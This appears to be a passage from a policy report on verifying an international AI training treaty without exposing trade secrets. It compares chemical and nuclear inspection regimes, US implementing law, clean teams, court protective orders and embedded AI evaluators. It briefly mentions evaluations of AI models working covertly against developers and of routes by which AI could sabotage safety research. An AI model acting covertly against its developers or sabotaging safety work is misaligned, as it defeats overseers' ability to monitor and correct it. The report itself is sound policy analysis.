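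The British guide advises companies to use managed access sparingly, because routine use makes inspectors suspicious and leads to more requests. An AI developer would struggle to follow that advice because most of what it owns is secret. The two sides should therefore agree in advance what will be covered and mark it on the floor plan, so that inspectors don't treat a covered rack as a sign of guilt. The host would still have to provide other evidence about whatever it hid.

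No state has ever requested a chemical challenge inspection, so the full procedure in Part X has run only in practice exercises. Its timetable would be dangerous in an AI treaty. The host learns which site inspectors want to see at least 12 hours before they reach the country, and may take up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them inside. Inspectors can use that time to watch vehicles leaving and to take air and soil samples around the perimeter. Those checks would not detect computer records leaving over a network, and a company could send the site's 2 terabytes of weights over a 10-gigabit connection in 27 minutes.

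### How inspectors entered centrifuge plants

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem at plants that enrich uranium in gas centrifuges. They had to check that a commercial plant was making only reactor fuel, without learning how its centrifuges worked. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) reports that disagreements, particularly over access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard approach for more than a decade.

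In November 1980, six holders of centrifuge enrichment technology and two inspectorates, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its European counterpart Euratom, set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project. *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984) reports that after two and a half years they settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access". Inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls without warning, but only a limited number of times. The lack of warning kept the operator from planning cheating around the visits, and the limit meant that inspectors seldom saw its machines. In a guide for plant designers, the IAEA describes an annual stocktake combined with monthly inspections, random unannounced inspections several times a year, or both.

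Inside a centrifuge hall, inspectors can follow a fixed route with visual barriers that hide the technology but leave the necessary pipes in view. They look for undeclared points where uranium could enter or leave, pipes missing from the drawings, and changes to the declared layout. Sensitive design papers can stay in an area that the operator or state controls, under both IAEA and state seals. The IAEA accepts curtains or covers only where keeping inspectors out of a location would not adequately protect the secret.

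This works because inspectors can learn a good deal about what the plant can do from its pipes, without seeing the valuable design inside the machines. Inspectors could check cables for the same purpose in halls where engineers had split the chips into small groups with only slow links between them, since using those halls for large-scale training would require rewiring them. In the developer's own halls, where fast links join thousands of chips, staff can switch from a permitted model to a forbidden one by changing software. Inspectors on a fixed route could count the chips and check the wiring there, but they would need the audit machine to identify the job the chips were running.

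According to *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay of UF6 Feed* (Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2009), inspectors were still using the compromise's basic approach in 2009, although it had not dealt with "undeclared feed", uranium that an operator secretly brings in, enriches and takes away. The IAEA later responded with randomised inspections and a "mailbox", into which the operator files its records without knowing when inspectors will come to compare them with the plant. A data centre could file a daily list of training jobs in the same way, and the inspectorate would not have to read it unless it visited.

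Walker also reports that by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Netherlands, their partner in an enrichment venture, would settle terms for the plant at Almelo without them. An American developer renting chips in another country could also be left out, because the host government would negotiate the facility agreement.

### What the MIRI draft includes and omits

The MIRI draft treaty is much less detailed about visits. In the version with a new international agency, *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It allows a challenge inspection if a majority of the agency's Executive Council approves. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's council rejects it, according to *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*. MIRI's rule gives companies more protection from frivolous requests, but it makes it easier for a state's allies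 to block a justified one.

The inspected state would have to grant access within 24 hours. Both that state and the state requesting the inspection would have to approve the inspectors. The table compares these terms with the older arrangements.

| Inspection | Notice | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, Schedule 2 site | 48 hours | 96 hours on site |
| Chemical, Schedule 3 site | 120 hours | 24 hours on site |
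| Chemical challenge inspection | 12 hours before arrival in the country, then up to 108 hours before access | 84 hours |
| Centrifuge halls | None | A limited number of visits a year |
| MIRI challenge inspection | 24 hours | 20 inspections a year in each member's territory |

The annual limit of 20 inspections applies to each country, so one company could receive all of them. A majority of the council can change the limit. American law gives individual chemical plants more protection. For most commercial sites, a warrant for a routine inspection requires that the site has had no more than one that year. An AI treaty could allow so few inspections only if it relied heavily on records, because the hypothetical training run lasts 69 days, while British Schedule 2 plants are inspected every three to four years on average.

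Article X requires inspectors to take "absolute care" to protect the inspected state's sensitive information and allows them to pass on to the council only what is pertinent to the treaty. This is better for companies than the unfiltered sharing in MIRI's other version. The agency's information division has a separate duty to take precautions to protect commercial secrets. But a company could not tell from this wording whether an inspector may photograph a rack, copy a log or question a researcher about a failed experiment. Article X does not provide for facility agreements, list protective measures, limit the length of a visit or set rules on notes or copies. During the 24 hours before entry, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it, but the article does not provide for monitoring the site's network connections.

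The whistleblower clause is more specific and voids any contract term, including a non-disclosure agreement, that would stop someone from reporting a violation of the treaty or another activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. It protects employees, contractors, suppliers and others who report credible information in good faith. Non-disclosure agreements would otherwise remain valid, so an employee still couldn't sell a training method to a competitor.

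This clause could still expose trade secrets, because a whistleblower may report to the agency or to any member government. If the United States and China both joined, a researcher at an American laboratory could lawfully give the Chinese government evidence of a violation. Article X also does not specify how much material a whistleblower may hand over, or whether someone who sends a whole code repository to prove one violation keeps the protection. Negotiators could limit protected reports to what the whistleblower reasonably believes is necessary evidence. They could also require people to go to the agency first, though this might deter those who don't trust the agency from reporting.

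### Clauses for an AI facility agreement

An agreement for a site like the hypothetical one should:

- name the treaty rule that inspectors are checking, and list the halls, machines and records they may examine for that purpose
- list what is off limits, with exceptions where the rule needs them, such as chip deliveries without prices
- say what happens with anything on neither list, for example that inspectors may question it through the audit machine until the two sides decide
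- fix the notice period, the longest permitted visit and the number of visits a year, both for the site and for the company
- require the company to save job lists, logs and network records as soon as notice arrives, and say who holds the seals
- mark the inspection route and permanent covers on a floor plan, and say how many covers inspectors may have lifted at random
- set the number of halls or racks that inspectors may choose, and let them announce their choice only after sealing the records
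- list the devices that inspectors may bring, what those devices may store and who checks that they are blank on departure
- list the questions that the audit machine may answer, with a cap on their number and on the length of each answer
- limit interviews to agreed subjects, and say who may be in the room
- define a class of information that never leaves the site, and say where the locked store is and when its contents must be destroyed
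- give the company time to review the draft report, including what readers could work out by combining it with public facts, and name every government that will receive it
- state which reports by staff no confidentiality contract can prevent, who may receive them and how much evidence staff may attach
- reopen the terms on a fixed date, and sooner if the company installs new chips, changes how it trains models or finds that inspectors have been missing something

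## Using a national authority as the go-between

When treaty inspectors want to visit a company, its government usually receives the request, tells the company and sends officials along on the visit. The office that handles this is called the national authority, and every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must have one. An AI treaty could give that office a small or large role, and the choice affects whether a company's secrets reach foreign inspectors, its own government or both.

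### Three ways to divide the work

The authority can act as an escort, a filter or an inspector. An escort brings international inspectors to the site and enforces the agreed limits, but lets them do their own checking. A filter collects the company's records and passes on only what the inspectorate needs. An authority that acts as inspector examines the site, and the international body checks some of its work.

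| Authority's role | What the authority sees | What the inspectorate sees | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escort | Whatever the inspectors see, plus the company's declarations | The site and records, within agreed limits | Inspectors learn secrets |
| Filter | The full records | Summaries and records with details blacked out | The authority removes evidence |
| Inspector | The site and the full records | The authority's findings and the samples it rechecks | The authority overlooks a breach and the rechecks miss it |

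Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which a state or international institution examines another state's activities itself, from indirect verification, in which it relies on an intermediary such as a domestic regulator. Escorted inspection is direct, filtering is indirect, and national inspection with international rechecks combines the two. Harack and colleagues expect verifiers to prefer direct verification because it gives them more reliable information. Provers are likely to prefer indirect verification because it lets them put barriers around their most valuable secrets.

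Some indirect arrangements are even less intrusive. In civil aviation, shipping and finance, international bodies assess how well states have written common standards into their own law. States can also send experts to review one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for rules against money laundering. An AI body that worked like this would learn few trade secrets, but it couldn't tell a suspicious government whether a particular 69-day training run had taken place.

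A treaty could use different arrangements for different checks. Inspectors who only count chips learn little about methods, so an escort is probably enough. When checks involve training code, national officials could run them on the audit machine and the inspectorate could repeat a sample of them.

### How the United States handles chemical inspections

For chemical inspections, the American national authority mainly escorts inspectors. The U.S. Code's *Title 22* gives that role to the State Department and makes it the country's contact point for the OPCW. President Clinton divided up most of the other work in *Executive Order 13128* (1999), two years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. In *Clinton Signs Order for CWC Implementation*, the Arms Control Association blamed the last six months of delay on a turf battle between the State and Commerce departments.

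The arrangement works as follows:

1. The State Department coordinates a group that includes the Defense, Justice, Commerce and Energy departments.
2. Commerce writes the reporting rules for industry. State sets the deadline and must approve the rules before Commerce issues them.
3. State, Defense, Commerce and Energy may help private sites complete their reports and prepare for inspectors.
4. The OPCW notifies State of an inspection, which cannot go ahead without State's authorisation. For a routine visit, State must send the company written notice within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The notice names the inspectors and explains why the OPCW chose the site.
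5. The government asks the company for consent. If the company refuses, Commerce can apply for a warrant.
6. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leads the visit as host and escort, and an FBI agent accompanies the team.
7. The company has at least seven working days to comment on the final report, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 716* (2014). BIS considers those comments when it writes its own.

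Under the U.S. Code, a company may refuse consent to an inspection "for any reason or no reason". For a routine inspection, the government then needs an administrative warrant. A judge must issue one promptly if the government's sworn statement shows, among other things, that the site is subject to routine inspection, that the OPCW selected it properly, and which areas and documents the search will cover. The judge normally hears only the government's side. Once the government has a warrant, the company cannot lawfully keep inspectors out. The Justice Department has argued that consent or an administrative warrant satisfies the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches.

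For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant. The warrant requires probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for believing that someone has broken the law. The accusing state might have good intelligence that it doesn't want to show to an American judge, so the warrant rule could block an inspection that the treaty allows. The President may also refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. Several leading AI developers supply the military, so a similar clause in an AI law could keep inspectors out of the laboratories that other states most want to see.

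The escort can protect the company in several ways during a visit. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires inspections to be as unintrusive as their purpose allows. Inspectors may not see technology covered by American arms-export rules without government permission, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) makes the company responsible for identifying it. Under the U.S. Code, the President may object to an inspector who would pose a risk to the country's security or "economic well-being", and no court can review the objection. Samples may not leave the United States for analysis.

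American law also bars staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration from joining the visit. This keeps a treaty inspection from doubling as a search for other offences. An AI law could bar competition, copyright and privacy officials for the same reason.

### What the government may do with the information

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from American federal agencies. A competitor could use it to ask for a company's treaty declarations, so section 6744 of the U.S. Code exempts confidential business information that the government obtains under the Convention. According to eCFR's *§ 718.1 Definition*, that term covers only categories that the implementing Act identifies. An AI law would need its own list, including weights, training code, data recipes and customers' files.

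The exemption keeps the information from people who file requests, but the government must still share it with:

- the OPCW and other member states, as the Convention provides
- a congressional committee with jurisdiction, if its chair or senior minority member asks in writing
- other federal agencies, to enforce the chemical weapons law "or any other law"

The last exception weakens the ban on environmental and workplace inspectors, because officials who went on the visit can pass on what they found. An AI developer might hand over a training log to prove the size of a run and later have the same log used against it in a copyright or antitrust case. Agencies must protect confidentiality in legal proceedings, but only as far as they can without harming the case.

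The government must also disclose information if it decides that disclosure is in the national interest. The executive order gives this decision to the State Department, working with the other departments, and rules out disclosures that would harm national security or law enforcement. State must normally notify the affected company at least 30 days before disclosing the information. If the company objects, the agency that wants to disclose the information must review the objection and hold a hearing. State must announce the outcome at least 10 days before disclosure. If State gives only 30 days' notice, the objection, hearing and decision must all happen within 20 days, leaving the company 10 days to seek a court order.

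The notice rule gives the company a chance to object but no veto, and the agency that made the proposal also hears the objections. State can skip the notice if national security or law enforcement requires it. The rule also doesn't apply to information that goes to Congress, the OPCW or other agencies for law enforcement. The executive order creates no rights that a company can enforce, so a company that sued would have to rely on the statute.

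An AI law could copy the exemption and the notice period, but it should narrow the phrase "any other law" and let someone outside the agency decide objections. It should also set a date for destroying the information, which section 6744 does not do. The section does extend its confidentiality rules, including criminal penalties, to OPCW staff.

### Adding a regional inspectorate

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has its own inspectors, who work for the European Commission. Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a Commission legal officer, describes the system in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). Nuclear operators report directly to the Commission, and their governments have no right to intervene. The Commission keeps central accounts of nuclear material and sends the IAEA monthly reports of changes, but the IAEA also takes its own measurements.

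The IAEA and Euratom took decades to settle how to share inspection work. The IAEA's *Safeguards in the European Union* explains that IAEA inspectors at first either watched Euratom's inspectors or worked with them in joint teams, depending on the type of plant, which duplicated a lot of work. In 1992 the two organisations adopted "one job, one person", under which a single inspector does each task and quality checks let both organisations draw their own conclusions. For a company with secrets, this also means fewer outsiders on site. The IAEA still makes some unannounced visits without telling the Commission beforehand.

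In one EU member state, IAEA inspectors found nuclear material that the operator's accounts had recorded as used up, discarded or turned into waste. The regional accounts had missed the material. The IAEA took no enforcement action, but the European Commission, which had powers over the operator that the IAEA lacked, issued a formal warning in 2021. The Commission can also place a plant under administration or withdraw its nuclear material. If an operator or state resists an inspection, the Commission can ask the president of the EU's Court of Justice to order the inspection, and the president must decide within three days.

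Argentina and Brazil created a smaller regional body, ABACC, in 1991. Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* calls it the world's only bilateral nuclear safeguards agency. Inspectors from both countries had carried out 3,000 inspections by 2018, according to ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries*. NTI, an American non-profit, says the IAEA checks ABACC's results with independent measurements. The two bodies avoid needless duplication and are supposed to take account of "preserving technological secrecy", but each must reach its own conclusions.

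ABACC, through which Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear sites, shows that two rivals can share an inspectorate for more than thirty years. A Chinese and American version would be harder for AI companies to accept, because they would face inspectors from a rival's country. A European inspectorate might suit them better, especially if its staff worked for a common institution rather than for national governments.

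### When the government shields its own champion

A national authority has a conflict of interest when its own state is under suspicion. The government may depend on the company's products, want it to beat foreign competitors, or have ordered the forbidden training run itself. An authority that screens what inspectors see could remove evidence of a violation and call it a trade secret.

Brazil's dispute with the IAEA in 2004 shows how hard it can be to tell commercial secrecy from concealment. Brazil was preparing to enrich uranium at its state-owned Resende plant and would not let inspectors see the centrifuges, which it said used new and commercially sensitive technology. ABACC was already inspecting Brazil, but the IAEA wanted a better view to make sure nobody was diverting material to weapons. The Arms Control Association reported that on a visit that October, inspectors saw pipes and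 valves while other components stayed behind panels. Its *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that the IAEA then accepted an inspection agreement.

Critics suspected that the panels were hiding something else. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil as Litmus Test* mentions persistent rumours that Brazil had secretly acquired a European or Pakistani centrifuge design. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* raises the more serious possibility that a hidden connection could let Brazil stockpile enriched uranium while inspectors thought the plant was inefficient. Neither concern proved that Brazil was cheating. The IAEA had already let the Brazilian navy cover centrifuges at a small pilot plant, which gave Brazil a precedent for covering them at a much larger one.

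An AI company could also use apparent inefficiency to hide a breach. The hypothetical training run performs 1.2 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. If the authority withheld the logs and reported utilisation of 30%, the total would appear to be:

50,000 × 10^15 × 0.30 × 6 × 10^6 = 9 × 10^25

The run would then seem to be below the 10^26 threshold, even though the chip count and dates were correct. The inspectorate therefore needs a way to test the figures that the authority wants to protect.

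**Joint teams** would put an international inspector beside the national one. This makes evidence harder to hide but exposes the secrets to both inspectors, so it loses much of the benefit of a go-between. Joint teams make the most sense for the few checks that decide whether a company has broken a rule.

**Random rechecks** expose less. Suppose the company files daily job lists under a mailbox system like the IAEA's, and the authority sends the inspectorate edited versions. To hide a second 69-day run, the authority would have to alter 69 of the year's 365 lists. If the inspectorate compared 10 randomly chosen lists with the originals, the chance of finding at least one alteration would be:

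1 − (296/365 × 295/364 × ... × 287/356) = 0.88

With five lists, the chance would be 65%. The authority must submit all the lists before it learns which ones the inspectorate will choose.

**Sealed originals** prevent the authority from correcting a false record just before a recheck. On the day it makes each list, the company would send the inspectorate a digital fingerprint of the list and put the list itself in a sealed store at the site. If every line had its own fingerprint, the authority could black out a line but not rewrite it unnoticed, and the audit machine could open one line without revealing the others. Each fingerprint should include a secret random number, because otherwise someone could work out a short entry, such as a chip count, by trying every likely value.

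A fingerprint only proves that a record hasn't changed since the company sealed it. If the company and its government agreed to falsify the list from the start, the false list would pass every later recheck. The best safeguard against this is for the inspectorate to use its own instruments. Power meters could show that supposedly idle halls were busy, although they couldn't reliably distinguish a forbidden training run from tenants' ordinary work. The company would want to examine the instruments first to make sure they didn't record anything else.

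Harack and colleagues suggest doing the most sensitive checks at a data centre in a neutral country, which both sides would inspect and jointly control. Software there would compare the company's records with fingerprints made during the original computation and release only the result. The company's government could no longer edit the evidence. But the company would have to send its secrets abroad in encrypted form, and Harack and colleagues warn that such a facility faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

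### When the company distrusts the authority

A company may worry more about its own government than about foreign inspectors, because the government can regulate it, sue it, buy from it and fund its competitors. Officials who receive a training recipe for treaty purposes might keep it for years, use it in a government AI project or share it with a contractor. The risk is greatest when the national authority filters what others receive, because it sees the details it removes.

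The simplest protection is to give the authority less information. Its officials could read sensitive records on site without taking copies, and the audit machine could report the same short result to both the authority and the inspectorate. If the authority had to keep a file, the law could allow its use only for treaty verification and require the authority to destroy it on a fixed date.

A foreign subsidiary has more reason to worry. If the hypothetical developer is American but rents its chips in a country that supports a leading AI company of its own, that country's authority would accompany the inspectors. To filter what they see, it would also read the training records. The developer might well prefer an international inspector with no national competitor to help.

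One solution is direct reporting, as in Euratom. The developer could send sealed records straight to the inspectorate and give the host government only the facts it needs to arrange the visit. A representative of the developer's home government could also observe. The host government might object that it is responsible for compliance on its territory and cannot answer for records it hasn't seen. European states accepted direct reporting after transferring some of their sovereign powers to a common institution, which the United States and China are unlikely to do. A more realistic compromise might let the host authority confirm that the records are complete and properly sealed without opening them.

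### Bodies that could do the job

No government has an office with all the powers and expertise that an AI national authority would need. The most likely candidates differ mainly in whether they can compel a company to cooperate.

| Place | Candidate | Current powers | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with BIS; both are in the Commerce Department | CAISI has tested models under voluntary agreements; BIS enforces export controls and can obtain warrants for chemical inspections | The Trade Secrets Act forbids federal staff to disclose trade secrets without legal authority |
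| Britain | AI Security Institute, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Has no statutory power to enter laboratories and relies on voluntary access | Contracts, the law of confidence and exemptions from freedom-of-information requests |
| EU | The Commission's AI Office | Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their developers | Article 78 of the AI Act |
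| China | Cyberspace Administration of China | Can inspect public generative AI services and require explanations of their training data and algorithms | Officials must keep commercial secrets that they learn during inspections |

The EU has the most developed combination of powers and protections. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. But the article does not mention an international inspectorate, so a treaty or an amendment would have to authorise sharing confidential information with one.

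The AI Office would also need broader powers. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and its duties for general-purpose models apply to those that developers place on the EU market. A treaty limit on training would have to cover models that a company never sells. The Act's provisions on evaluating general-purpose models let the Commission request access to source code, but they do not provide for searches of data centres.

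China's rules on generative AI give officials unusually direct access to information about training data, but they apply to services offered to the public, not internal research. A foreign company might also doubt the promise of confidentiality, because China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work.

Britain and the United States would need new legislation for compulsory inspections. They already have chemical inspection systems to copy, and the AI Security Institute and CAISI could supply staff who understand the models. But developers might share less with these bodies in voluntary tests if the same staff could later help enforce a treaty. A separate enforcement office would reduce that problem. The United States already has a similar division of work, in which BIS handles warrants and escorts while CAISI tests models.

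CAISI's mandate also creates a conflict of interest. When the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in 2025, it also told the center to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. American developers might welcome that as protection for their secrets, but it would give other governments a good reason to insist on rechecking CAISI's findings.

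## Choosing and binding the people who see the secrets

However a treaty divides the work between national officials and international inspectors, someone will occasionally have to read a company's code or question its researchers. Merging companies, American courts and, more recently, AI developers have all let selected outsiders see such secrets. They keep the group small and control what it can take away, and some also restrict where its members may work afterwards.

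### Clean teams in mergers

Two competitors that plan to merge need to estimate what the merger is worth. The estimate may depend on prices, costs and customer contracts that competitors are not normally allowed to share. If they shared this information and the deal collapsed, each company would go back to competing with a firm whose prices it knew. They can instead give the material to a clean team, a small, screened group that studies it and passes on only agreed conclusions.

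Most members are outside lawyers, accountants or consultants. The companies can add employees who have no part in pricing, sales or strategy for competing products. Recently retired managers are useful because they know the business but no longer make decisions in it. Each member signs an agreement not to discuss the files with anyone outside the team.

Lawyers decide which files enter the team's secure data room. Suppose the team finds that joint purchasing would save $40 million a year. It can report that total, but not what a particular supplier charges either company. Competition lawyers check each report before executives see it, and remove or combine any figures that would reveal a customer or a current price. If the merger falls through, the team returns or destroys the files. Employees who served on the team usually don't work on competing products for an agreed period, often six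 months to two years.

Regulators can fine companies that skip these steps. In 2018 the European Commission fined the telecoms company Altice €124.5 million for taking control of PT Portugal before it had permission. Among other things, Altice had received detailed commercial information about PT Portugal without any confidentiality agreement. European courts later reduced the fine slightly.

An AI clean team could read training records and report only that a run stayed below the treaty limit. But a competition lawyer would be the wrong person to approve its reports, because spotting harmless-looking facts that together reveal a secret takes more technical knowledge than recognising a price list. A merger team can usually assume that the files are genuine because the merging companies want their deal to succeed, but inspectors can't make that assumption.

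### Source code in American lawsuits

Lawsuits are closer to treaty inspection because the two sides distrust each other. A court can issue a protective order, which limits who may see the evidence disclosed in a lawsuit and what they may do with it. The federal court for Northern California, which hears many technology cases, publishes a model order for patent and trade secret disputes, and the order's strictest rules apply to source code.

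Under the model order, a company's outside lawyers and approved experts may read its opponent's code, but its engineers and executives may not. An expert must not be a past or current employee of either side or of a competitor, or expect to become one. Before showing an expert any code, the lawyers must tell the code's owner who employs the expert and who has paid for the expert's work in the field over the past five years. The owner has 14 days to object. If the two sides can't agree, the owner has to persuade the judge that the risk of harm outweighs the need for that expert.

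The experts read the code on a computer with no network connection, in a secured room that is usually at the office of the owner's lawyers. They can search the code but not copy it. The owner may watch them, but only to make sure that nobody is copying. They can ask for printouts of short passages they need for court papers, but not for printouts to read at leisure. Individual orders often cap the number of consecutive pages and the total number of pages that can be printed. The lawyers must keep a list of everyone who has seen the code and lock up the printouts.

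For two years after the case ends, anyone who saw the code must not work on patent applications in the same field. Somebody who knows about a competitor's unreleased product could draft a patent that covers it, perhaps without meaning to. In 1980 a federal appeals court observed that even well-intentioned people find it very hard to compartmentalise what they have learned. An inspector who has read about a failed training experiment faces the same difficulty when later advising an AI company on what to try next.

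A judge can enforce these rules by making the offender pay costs, excluding evidence or holding someone in contempt. In a patent case between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's law firm, Quinn Emanuel, failed to black out confidential licence terms in an expert's report that reached dozens of people at Samsung in 2012. Two years later the judge ordered the firm to pay Apple and Nokia about $2 million for their legal costs, but the payment couldn't undo the disclosure.

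An AI treaty could copy the room and the printing limits with few changes, but not the definition of an expert. Most people who understand frontier training runs have worked for one of a handful of competing developers, so barring anyone who had ever worked for a competitor would leave the inspectorate with very few candidates.

### How newspapers searched OpenAI's training data

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used millions of its articles to train AI models without permission. The newspaper's lawyers and experts had to search OpenAI's training data for those articles. OpenAI let them, along with the *Daily News* and other newspapers, run searches on virtual machines it had set aside. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on somebody else's hardware, so OpenAI kept control of the data and the equipment.

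Authors who were suing OpenAI in California agreed to especially strict terms in 2024. Their lawyers would inspect the training data at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no network connection. They had to sign a visitors' log and a non-disclosure agreement, and leave phones and cameras outside. They could take notes but could not copy any of the data into them.

On 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the newspapers' search programs and results on one of the machines used for the inspection. The newspapers' lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or many of the file names. The newspapers argued that without these they could not use the results to show where their articles had gone into the models. They had to redo about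 a week's work, but did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the data on purpose.

OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested. It said that the drive was only meant for temporary storage and that it had no reason to think any files were lost. Even if OpenAI was right, the company being examined had been able to erase its examiners' work by accident. At a treaty inspection, an accident like that could look like a cover-up, and it might be impossible to prove that it wasn't one.

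The newspapers also argued that OpenAI was better placed to search its own data. That might be reasonable in a lawsuit, where a judge can punish a false answer, but treaty inspectors could not rely on a search run by the company they suspect. They would do better to store every program and result in two sealed places at the site and require both sides to be present for any change to the machines.

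A judge can also widen access as a case develops. In January 2026 the court upheld an order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant. A treaty would need its own way to decide quickly on such requests for access.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers have recently begun to admit outsiders without a court order. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information on computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions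 and as much of their evidence as they can.

*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, gives the fullest account of the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They do not see customers' data, legally privileged material or, normally, the architecture of the models. Anthropic reasons that evaluators also work with other companies, and that a leak of the architecture would be damaging, while a risk assessment seldom requires it. When it does, staff can share the architecture with explicit internal approval.

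METR also has to keep the six separate from the rest of its staff, including people who work with Anthropic on other projects. This matters because METR will soon know a good deal about OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to intermediate versions of the model and monitoring records.

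On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory; and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that.

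| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Approved staff for six weeks |
| Access | Most internal tools and systems; no customer data, privileged material or, usually, architecture | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records; approved researchers | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |
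| Redaction | Only in agreed categories, but Anthropic decides what falls into them | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; OpenAI may ask for a delay | One report, with nothing about models that only OpenAI uses; OpenAI may ask for a delay |
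| Right to explain limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In September, OpenAI published principles for assessors. One was that the company should have time to fix problems before anyone publishes them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but it would be much less sensible for evidence that a company had broken a treaty, because the company could use the time to destroy the rest of the evidence.

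NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports two other objections from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four appear to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx says such conversations help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

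Treaty inspectors counting chips would gain almost nothing from access to a developer's Slack, while those checking a research ban might need a machine to search the messages. Apollo's rule on employees would be a mistake under any treaty that protects whistleblowers, because the company would learn who wanted to talk. Mowshowitz also quotes a rule that Apollo may not publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. An inspectorate could accept the requirement to establish information independently and treat interviews as leads to check against records.

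METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For this assessment Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders know how much is missing, but they still have to trust METR about what the missing evidence contained.

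An earlier review suggests that people who don't see the hidden evidence can be too reassured. In October METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report under older terms, which let Anthropic block publication. Anthropic used neither that power nor its right to redact the review. METR agreed that the overall risk was low. But 春夏冬 reports that after reading the unredacted version, METR thought that two routes to sabotage of safety research were riskier than the public version implied, and that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker.

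Evaluators are also targets for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys to public models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to get internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near misses. An inspectorate would attract more capable attackers, which is another reason to keep secrets at each company's site.

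### What a treaty can borrow

Evaluators depend on the company's goodwill in ways that inspectors should not. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves Transluce's staff in advance and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce refuses payment, can take disputes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will report which requests OpenAI turned down. These are good protections for a voluntary pilot, but an evaluator that annoys the company may not be invited back, and a company under suspicion could decline the awkward requests.

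Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Rival states would want something close to that, but Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible. Existing evaluator arrangements are therefore good evidence that outsiders can work inside an AI company, but they provide little evidence that those outsiders could catch a company determined to cheat.

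Private reviewers can also have more time than treaty inspectors. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, spent two months on a trial review of one part of an Anthropic risk report. It received 110 pages of extra material and asked more than 70 follow-up questions, according to 春夏冬. At most commercial sites, chemical inspectors have one to four days. In that time, a clean team could answer a few narrow questions about a training run, but could not judge a company's safety practices.

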